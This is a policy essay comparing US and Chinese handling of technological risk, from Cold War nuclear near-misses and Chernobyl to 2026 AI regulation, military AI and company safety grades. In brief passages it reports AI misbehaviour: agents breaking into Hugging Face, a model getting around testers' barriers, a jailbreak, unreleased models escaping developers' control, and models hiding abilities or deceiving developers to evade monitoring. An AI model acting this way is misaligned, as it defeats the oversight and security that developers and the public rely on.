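Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell out. Both were set to "safe", but the break-up did some of what a crew does to arm a bomb, such as pulling the safety pins, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). One bomb went through several of the steps that lead to an explosion before a switch, still in the safe position, stopped it. The crash turned the other bomb's switch to "armed" but broke its electrical contacts.

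Parker F. Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in 1969. According to Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, Jones wrote that two of the bomb's four safety mechanisms didn't work in the air and a third failed during the fall. The only one left was a low-voltage switch of a type that had failed in other incidents. Connecticut Public (2013) reported that the public learned of his memo only in 2013, when the journalist Eric Schlosser gave it to *The Guardian*.

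Armed bombers were in the air because American commanders feared a Soviet surprise attack. In 1958 an officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". But a Sandia study the next year described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because keeping bombs ready for use meant accepting some risk. The flights continued for seven years after Goldsboro. The Pentagon stopped them only after two more nuclear-armed B-52s had crashed, in Spain and Greenland (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found four types of weapon that needed urgent attention because they might explode in an accident, and in 1986 all four were still a concern.

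Commanders also resisted permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent a crew from using a nuclear weapon without a code from above. McNamara told Blair (2004) that as defence secretary he had personally made sure Minuteman missiles had them. But Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, maintains that until 1977 the unlocking code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force denies this. Blair thinks commanders worried more about locks delaying a wartime launch than about a rogue crew. If he is right, even the defence secretary didn't know how well his own missiles were locked, and a foreign government would have had little chance of finding out.

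### False warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Test software had somehow got into the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The following June, a computer twice sent messages with twos in place of some of the zeros, a fault the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip. Bomber crews prepared for an attack by 2 missiles and then by 200.

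During one of these alarms, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Brzezinski was about to call the president when the aide called back to say other warning systems had detected nothing.

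Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter that there should be "no errors in such matters". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". State Department adviser Marshall Shulman thought the reply insulting and worried that officials had become complacent about false alerts. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts but said that the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible.

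NORAD had made a similar mistake 17 years earlier. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, it received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The report came from a test tape that a radar operator had inserted, as the political scientist Scott Sagan recounts in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan found that commanders didn't change the relevant procedures afterwards.

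### Soviet warnings and the Chernobyl reactor

The Soviet Union also had to rely on one officer's judgement. On 26 September 1983 its new early-warning satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the sensors. Relations between the two countries were already dangerous that year, and an American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that Washington might have put them "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). American newspapers had reported the November 1979 alarm within two days, but the public didn't hear about Petrov's until the 1990s.

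Soviet engineers knew about some of the faults in the Chernobyl reactor, in Ukraine, before it exploded during a safety test on 26 April 1986. In this type of reactor, the cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction, so when water boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil more water. The control rods, which slow the reaction, had graphite sections on their lower ends. Lowering the rods from their highest position pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and briefly increased the power there. The operators had broken the rules by withdrawing almost all the rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods probably made the surge worse.

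Soviet engineers had noticed this effect in 1983, while starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania, but the designers neither corrected it nor properly explained the danger to operators. In August 1986 Soviet officials told an international meeting that the operators were mainly to blame. An international safety group accepted most of this account at first, but in 1992 it put much more of the blame on the design and on poor attitudes to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

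After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, Soviet officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, a neighbouring town of nearly 50,000 people. They announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The Soviet government had also kept quiet about the danger to its own citizens after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

The United States had also failed to act on a warning before its worst reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio 18 months earlier, and an engineer at the manufacturer had asked for clearer instructions, but these never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Three Mile Island did have a strong containment building, which Chernobyl lacked, and it kept in most of the radioactive material. A presidential commission published its findings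 within seven months. Cold War rivalry explains little about either accident. The Soviet government wanted a lot of cheap electricity quickly, and would probably have wanted it even without an American rival.

### The deaths of 1967

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three American astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a launch rehearsal. Pure oxygen filled the cabin, much of the material inside was flammable, and the hatch opened inwards, so they couldn't escape in time. NASA hadn't classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

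After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's review board criticised the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control, but did not blame the race to the Moon. Its records do suggest haste. The contractor delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant tasks unfinished, and engineers made 623 changes after it arrived. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had cared too much about the schedule.

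Less than three months later, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his Soyuz 1 spacecraft failed. All three attempts to test the spacecraft without a crew had gone wrong. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten crewed missions. Diaries and memoirs from the Soviet programme describe political pressure for a success. Only weak testimony supports the popular story that engineers listed 203 faults and that Komarov flew to save his friend Yuri Gagarin.

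Both programmes had rushed, and both responded to the deaths by stopping crewed flights for at least 18 months and changing their spacecraft. Both resumed in October 1968. They differed much more in openness. NASA's board reported within about ten weeks, and Congress questioned officials in public. The Soviet government announced Komarov's death the same day but kept the failed tests secret. It had also hidden the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut who was fatally burned in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961. NASA might have been more careful if it had known about his death, although it had already seen oxygen fires in its own tests.

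Nobody has died in flight on a Soviet or Russian spacecraft since 1971. NASA lost 14 astronauts on its space shuttles, seven of them on Challenger in 1986. The race to the Moon was long over by then, but the inquiry into the accident found that an ambitious launch schedule had put pressure on managers.

### China's nuclear weapons and SARS

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Other countries can't verify a promise about a future war, but for decades China's practice was consistent with it. China kept a small arsenal and stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Separate storage made an accident like Goldsboro less likely and prevented a false warning from leading to an immediate launch. Sagan recommends that the United States and Russia adopt a similar arrangement. In this respect China was more careful than either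 superpower, although a shortage of money and technology may explain some of its restraint.

China also took at least one extraordinary risk. In October 1966 Marshal Nie Rongzhen ordered a missile launch that carried a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across the country. Sagan writes that Nie knew the risks but wanted a public success to protect the weapons programme from radicals during the Cultural Revolution. His haste had more to do with domestic politics than with a foreign rival.

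China's nuclear posture is changing. It has built hundreds of missile silos, and the Pentagon says China is preparing to launch some missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. American commanders saw similar reasons to do this in the 1960s. A 1968 Air Force history called firing on warning "the best military answer" to missiles from Soviet submarines, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). If China adopts this policy, rivalry with the United States will have made its arsenal more vulnerable to false alarms.

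China was much less careful in 2003, when it concealed the spread of SARS, a new respiratory disease that killed nearly 800 people worldwide. The first cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but the government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than officials admitted. The government then dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's case count from 37 to 339.

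SARS was a natural disease, so the case is better evidence about China's honesty than about how carefully it handles technology. China learned from SARS and built a national system for hospitals to report infections online, but police in Wuhan still reprimanded Li Wenliang in 2020.

China's record with civilian technology is better. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his work, that the country has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. But New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, which advises the United States on competing with China, argues that officials put nuclear expansion first and regulators couldn't keep up. It describes a risk of future accidents, which could exist alongside a good record so far. Secrecy makes the record harder to check. Three years after a 2022 airliner crash killed 132 people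 in southern China, the government had not published a full report.

### Reliable organisations and normal accidents

Researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent such failures. Supporters of "high reliability" theory think an organisation can make up for human weaknesses. *High reliability organizations* (2019) explains that, on this theory, leaders must put safety first, install independent backups, let people near a problem act quickly, and learn from mistakes and near-misses.

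The sociologist Charles Perrow thinks some systems will eventually have serious accidents, which he calls "normal accidents", however well people run them. These accidents happen in systems so complex that nobody can foresee how all the parts will interact, and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow includes nuclear power stations, nuclear weapons and space missions among these systems.

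Sagan examined American nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow. He added that people within an organisation have conflicting interests. Leaders prefer to blame an operator because changing the system is expensive, so operators hide mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without authorisation. Someone then altered the evidence to hide this from senior commanders.

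Backups can also create new dangers. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling above its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, to check whether any loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. If the plane had crashed and its bombs had exploded, the explosion would have seemed to confirm an attack that wasn't happening. In 1968 a B-52 on this mission did crash near Thule, though without a nuclear explosion.

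The 1979 and 1980 false warnings fit Perrow's theory best, because small faults spread quickly through a complicated network. But officers also checked independent sensors and stopped the response, as high reliability theory recommends. The evidence from Goldsboro is also mixed, because several safety devices failed but the last one worked. Sagan himself concluded that the military had done better than anyone should have expected, in a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. No American weapon ever exploded by accident, but there were near-misses, so the absence of a disaster can't settle the argument between optimists and pessimists.

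Chernobyl was partly a normal accident, because the reactor was complex and the final surge took seconds. But engineers already knew about the problem with the control rods, so Sagan's account of why organisations fail to learn fits better than Perrow's account of unforeseeable failures. Sagan's account also fits Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 better, since people knew that oxygen fires were dangerous and that the Soyuz tests had failed. The Apollo and Soyuz programmes later improved, which supports high reliability theory, although NASA's shuttle accidents suggest that an organisation can lose good habits. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson doubt that high reliability practices are much use in complex, high-risk systems.

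If Perrow is right, an accident with a complex AI system that acts faster than people can would be weak evidence of recklessness, unless officials had ignored earlier warnings.

### Helping a rival avoid accidents

Either superpower could suffer from the other's accident, so each had a selfish reason to make its rival safer. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described American safeguards, including locks, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. Both superpowers eventually had tight central control over their weapons, as Sagan (2001) notes in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*. It is hard to know how much American advice contributed, because Soviet leaders already had a strong motive to restrain their officers.

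American officials later debated whether to share the locks with China and Pakistan. Supporters said that anyone with nuclear weapons should have the locks. Opponents feared revealing how American warheads worked. Pakistan worried that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons. Sagan also objects that better safety devices might encourage a country to keep a large arsenal ready to launch.

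Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American efforts to share safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that sharing complex technology takes more than willingness. A simple idea can be conveyed in a speech, but complex technology also requires practical knowledge that experts pass on by working together, which depends on trust built over years.

American and Chinese nuclear scientists have some experience of working together. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) dates nuclear cooperation to the years after the political opening of the 1970s and describes China as "eager to learn". *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that Stanford experts worked with Chinese agencies on protection against nuclear terrorism from 2014 to 2020.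 The two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since ended the official work there, although unofficial experts met at the centre in July 2026.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the weapon locks. It suggests that the United States could help China with procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents, but that sharing technical methods might also make Chinese AI more capable. Ding's findings suggest that this caution has a drawback, because experts who never work together on technical problems may lack the relationships they need when a more difficult safety method becomes worth sharing.

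Telling a rival about an accident requires less trust. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to improve their safeguards and to notify each other immediately of any nuclear weapons accident or unexplained warning that might lead to war. They added a secret protocol on emergency messages in 1976, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). But Brezhnev's 1979 complaint about the false alarm relied on press reports, so Washington doesn't seem to have given him a satisfactory explanation under the agreement. Xiao's proposed channel for AI incidents could have the same weakness if officials wait to report an incident until they know what went wrong.

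Countries agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident only five months after Chernobyl. It requires governments to quickly report any civilian or military reactor accident that could spread dangerous radiation abroad. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary, and the convention has no strong means of enforcement. In 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium spread across Europe, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant. Russia denied responsibility.

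### Government, rivalry and experience

Democracies and dictatorships differed more in what they disclosed than in whether they took risks. Even then, the difference was clearest in civilian programmes.

| Event | First public news | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, US, 1961 | Same day | Jones's memo, after 52 years |
| Apollo 1, US, 1967 | Same day | About 10 weeks |
| Soyuz 1, Soviet Union, 1967 | Same day | About two decades |
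| False warning, US, November 1979 | 2 days | Records declassified decades later |
| False warning, Soviet Union, 1983 | 1990s | 1990s |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Nearly 3 days | 6 years |
| SARS, China, 2002–03 | About 3 months | About 5 months |

American newspapers, courts and congressional committees could force civilian agencies to explain their actions, but they had much less power over nuclear secrets. An American advantage in openness may therefore apply to a company's public chatbot but not to a classified military system.

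Rivalry did the most harm where safety conflicted directly with being ready or being first. The United States flew armed bombers over its own towns because it feared a surprise attack, and both superpowers rushed their space programmes. But Chernobyl, SARS and Challenger happened without much pressure from a foreign rival. Ending the AI race would remove one reason to take risks, but companies would still want profits and officials would still want to avoid embarrassment.

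Both kinds of government learned more from accidents that killed people in public than from near-misses. NASA and the Soviet space programme redesigned their spacecraft within two years of the 1967 deaths. The Soviet Union modified its other Chernobyl-type reactors after 1986, though it had known about the control-rod flaw for three years. By contrast, the United States kept flying armed bombers for seven years after Goldsboro, and test data caused a false missile warning in 1979, as it had in 1962. AI developers have so far had mostly near-misses and limited incidents to learn from.

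## How the American and Chinese governments handle AI now

China requires companies to test and register most AI services before offering them to the public. The United States has no federal law like this, but in June 2026 its government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable models. These facts don't show which government is more careful, because most of the Chinese tests check for forbidden content and the American government has not published the framework it now uses to review new models.

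### The American order and the June withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

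A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that resisted human control, would not fall under the framework unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that companies can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find serious problems. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it doesn't cover Chinese models such as Kimi K3 that Americans can download.

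Ten days after Trump signed the order, and three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the company's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the American public lost access too. Officials apparently acted because Amazon had reported a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. They had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The models became available again on 1 July.

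OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request gave it to only a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The think tank is critical of Trump but accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. Just Security, a legal affairs site, expected the courts to block any permit system that had no basis in statute. But a court can rule only if someone sues, and OpenAI complied with the government's request instead.

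The withdrawal is good evidence that Washington can stop a frontier model and will sometimes accept a commercial cost to do so, but weaker evidence that it knows which models to stop. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over a military contract, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the decision was about safety. The model was off the market for 19 days, about a fifth of the 93-day American lead that Raschka measured in December. Anthropic could continue its research during that time, so the withdrawal probably shortened the lead by much less than 19 days.

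### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who can read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because other countries test models too, and Britain's AI Security Institute caught Kimi K3 getting around its barriers.

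The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release any, according to The Information.

Some of this secrecy makes sense. A published hacking test could help a developer keep a model's score just below the threshold, or show attackers which skills the government fears most. But officials could say which dangers they test for, and what would make them delay a release, without revealing the tests. At present, a Chinese official can't tell whether the American government checks new models for signs that they might escape control.

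### Proposals in Congress and laws in the states

In early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

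The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would give the administration's present practice a legal basis. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, about as long as the whole race from automated AI programming to superhuman AI takes in Gan's model.

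Without waiting for Congress, the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

Some states already have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Under these laws, a reportable incident can include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. A federal draft from earlier in 2026 left this out, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws address loss of control more directly than the president's order, but California's relies mainly on disclosure and does not let the state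 block a release.

### How China tests and registers models

Sheehan judges that China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over the past four years. Its main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion, a category that in practice covers most chatbots.

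A technical standard from February 2024 set out the tests. The company must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample. A third set contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject.

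The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A company could therefore train and run a very powerful model internally without registering it, even though the model could escape control before release. The American framework has a similar weakness, because it gives the government access only shortly before a model leaves the company.

### Political control and protection from catastrophe

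A test for insults to the Communist Party does nothing to stop an AI system from copying itself to another computer. China's rules are strict, but strictness is evidence of care about catastrophe only if the rules address it. They have several purposes:

- **Political control.** The first group of risks in the 2024 standard covers violations of "core socialist values", such as content that encourages people to overthrow the state. Sheehan writes that China's early regulations aimed to stop AI from disrupting existing controls on information.
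- **Protecting users and preventing fraud.** Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Labels help people spot fakes, though they also help censors. China has strict rules for companion chatbots too. A draft from December 2025 required a person to take over a conversation if the user threatened suicide.
- **Preventing catastrophe.** The official safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 discuss loss of control, and the later version also covers help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But they are guidance, not law. The May 2026 rules for AI agents come closer to a practical safeguard because they address what a system does as well as what it says.

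Chinese regulators have reused tools built for the first purpose to serve the others. They already have a system for registering and testing models, so they could add a test for help with dangerous pathogens more quickly than a country starting from nothing. Sheehan adds that the rules did not dramatically slow Chinese innovation, which fits Scott Alexander's argument that modest safety rules slow development only slightly.

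Checking a chatbot's answers for forbidden content is much easier than finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. Sheehan writes that technical research on frontier safety is a newer field in China than in the United States. Chinese regulators have shown through censorship that they can make companies comply, but not that they know what to require of a superhuman system.

American AI policy has political aims too. Trump issued an order against "woke AI" that affects which models the government buys. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of its release, but it gives no example of this happening. China's political rules apply much more widely because they cover chatbots for the general public.

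### Stopping a model and reporting accidents

Chinese regulators can refuse to register a service or order a company to suspend it. They also have a lot of informal power over business. In November 2020 they halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a giant financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin.

The American and Chinese governments have less power over a model once a company publishes its weights. If the Chinese government decided that Kimi K3 was dangerous, it could shut down Moonshot's service but could not delete the copies on other people's computers. The American government has the same problem with American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo. But the leading American models are closed, so the government can cut off access to them after release, as it did in June. China would need to find the danger before release, so it needs better pre-release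 tests than the United States does.

Neither national government has a reliable system for informing the public about AI accidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate in September that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The groups want tougher regulation, so they have reason to stress the companies' failures. Still, OpenAI could decide for itself how much to publish about the break-in at Hugging Face.

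Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. These reports may help officials respond, but they don't inform other countries or the public. A lower number of known AI accidents in China could therefore mean that fewer happened or that fewer became public.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help identify targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings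 by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, The Next Web reported.

The public evidence does not establish whether Maven suggested the school as a target, or how carefully anyone checked it. Officers working from an old map could have made the same mistake without AI. At a thousand strikes a day, or one every 86 seconds on average, decisions may have been rushed, but the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target because many teams can work at once.

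The strike is serious evidence about American conduct even if the software worked as intended. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving has wrong information and the system encourages them to move quickly. The Pentagon has been silent for nearly nine months, whereas NASA's inquiry into the Apollo 1 fire reported in about ten weeks.

### American policy on military AI

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The version of the directive in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not require a person to approve every attack. Officials must review certain autonomous weapons, but the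 Pentagon has repeatedly refused to discuss which ones, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' use of their own judgement. The deadline was in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. An annual review could make the policy safer by keeping it up to date, or weaken it a little each year. CSIS' *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before.

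The order for the rewrite is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI faster. It requires their AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders new testing methods. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system on which American forces depend. This rule would keep a supplier from switching off soldiers' equipment during a battle, but it also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault in a military system must persuade the government to act.

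The memorandum accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and promises that the United States will "responsibly accelerate". The public text gives no evidence for this contrast. Unless officials have secret evidence, the claim is an example of the asymmetric assumption. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the memorandum as an instruction to adopt AI faster.

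In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the company, a step the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented. Officials were trying to remove these limits and did not offer to write them into law, though an elected government has good reason to object when a private company decides what its army may do.

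The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots, and wants it to begin work by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities", according to a document quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Congress has promoted military AI while also trying to limit its risks. The defence law for 2026 requires senior Pentagon officials to form a committee on the risks of advanced AI, including AGI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In June a Senate committee approved a draft of the next defence law that urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would also require that operators be able to intervene or shut a system down, create a record of failures and near-misses, and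 forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Tracking near-misses could be especially useful because, in the Cold War record, people learned little from most accidents until someone died. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check these weapons, and the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### What is known about China's military AI

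China's official position sounds more restrictive than America's, but the ban it has supported would still let it build and use most autonomous weapons. At United Nations talks in 2018, China backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It defined these as weapons that nobody could stop after launch and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few weapons that an army would want fit that description. Jiang, the defence ministry spokesman, said in March 2026 that humans must remain in charge of military AI, but he did not explain how much control a commander must have over a particular weapon.

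China's armed forces are preparing to use AI. China predicted "intelligent warfare" in its 2019 defence white paper, and in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and robotic "wolves" at a parade in Beijing. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described adapting Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Parades and research papers show ambition, but little about which AI systems the armed forces use or how carefully they test them.

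China is not known to have published a detailed counterpart to Directive 3000.09. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no wartime record comparable to the American one. Its lack of an incident like the one in Minab is therefore not evidence that its military would use AI more carefully.

Both governments say that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and their presidents agreed on this in 2024. Neither government has accepted a binding international limit on autonomy in conventional weapons.

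### Comparing the two governments

The table applies the five claims in "this country will handle AI responsibly" to both governments. It covers catastrophic risk but not political content.

| Claim | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk | Yes for hacking; the June order says nothing about loss of control | Yes, including loss of control, in official frameworks |
| Wants to reduce it | Partly: it withdrew two models but is speeding up military AI | Partly: it has rules for agents, but its frontier frameworks are voluntary |
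| Is able to reduce it | Can stop closed models; quality of its tests unknown | Can stop services but not copies of open models; quality of its frontier tests unknown |
| Would do so when behind | Unknown, because it is ahead | Regulates while behind, but at little known cost to its progress |
| Keeps its promises to other states | No binding AI agreement with China to judge by | No binding AI agreement with the United States to judge by |

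Secrecy explains some of the unknowns. The American government classifies its hacking tests and withholds its framework, so outsiders can't judge how good its reviews are. Both militaries hide how they test their weapons, as most militaries do. The American column doesn't show how the government acts when it is behind in AI, but that is only because the United States leads, so more openness wouldn't fill this gap.

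China has fallen behind the United States in AI, yet it has added rules for companion chatbots and agents instead of loosening its regulations. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the claim that Beijing will be reckless because it is losing, since the new rules barely slow the development of more powerful models. A Chinese decision to delay a frontier model for safety while an American competitor moved ahead would be stronger evidence.

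American policy also changes more visibly from one president to the next. Trump cancelled his predecessor's main AI order in January 2025 and replaced the 2024 memorandum on military AI last June. His own order said it did not impose licensing, but ten days later his administration forced two models off the market. Although that reversal made the government stricter, a Chinese negotiator could still reasonably ask how long any American policy will last. Chinese policy looks steadier, but an American negotiator would have to consider that officials in Beijing can change course without explaining themselves to a legislature or a free press.

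## How American and Chinese AI developers handle risk now

Both governments depend on companies to build frontier models, so a few firms do much of each country's work on AI risk. Most public comparisons of these firms come from Western organisations, which generally rate the leading American developers above the Chinese ones. But American developers differ a lot, and the highest-rated ones have weakened some of their promises, partly because they expect competitors to be less careful.

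### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, including AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Grades range from F (0 points) to A (4 points).

| Company | Country | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
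|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
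| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two grades apart. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and its safety framework has no rule for what happens to a release if a model crosses a danger threshold.

Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain, and one, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether he judged the Chinese companies differently. The index also leaves out Moonshot and covers evidence only up to 3 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

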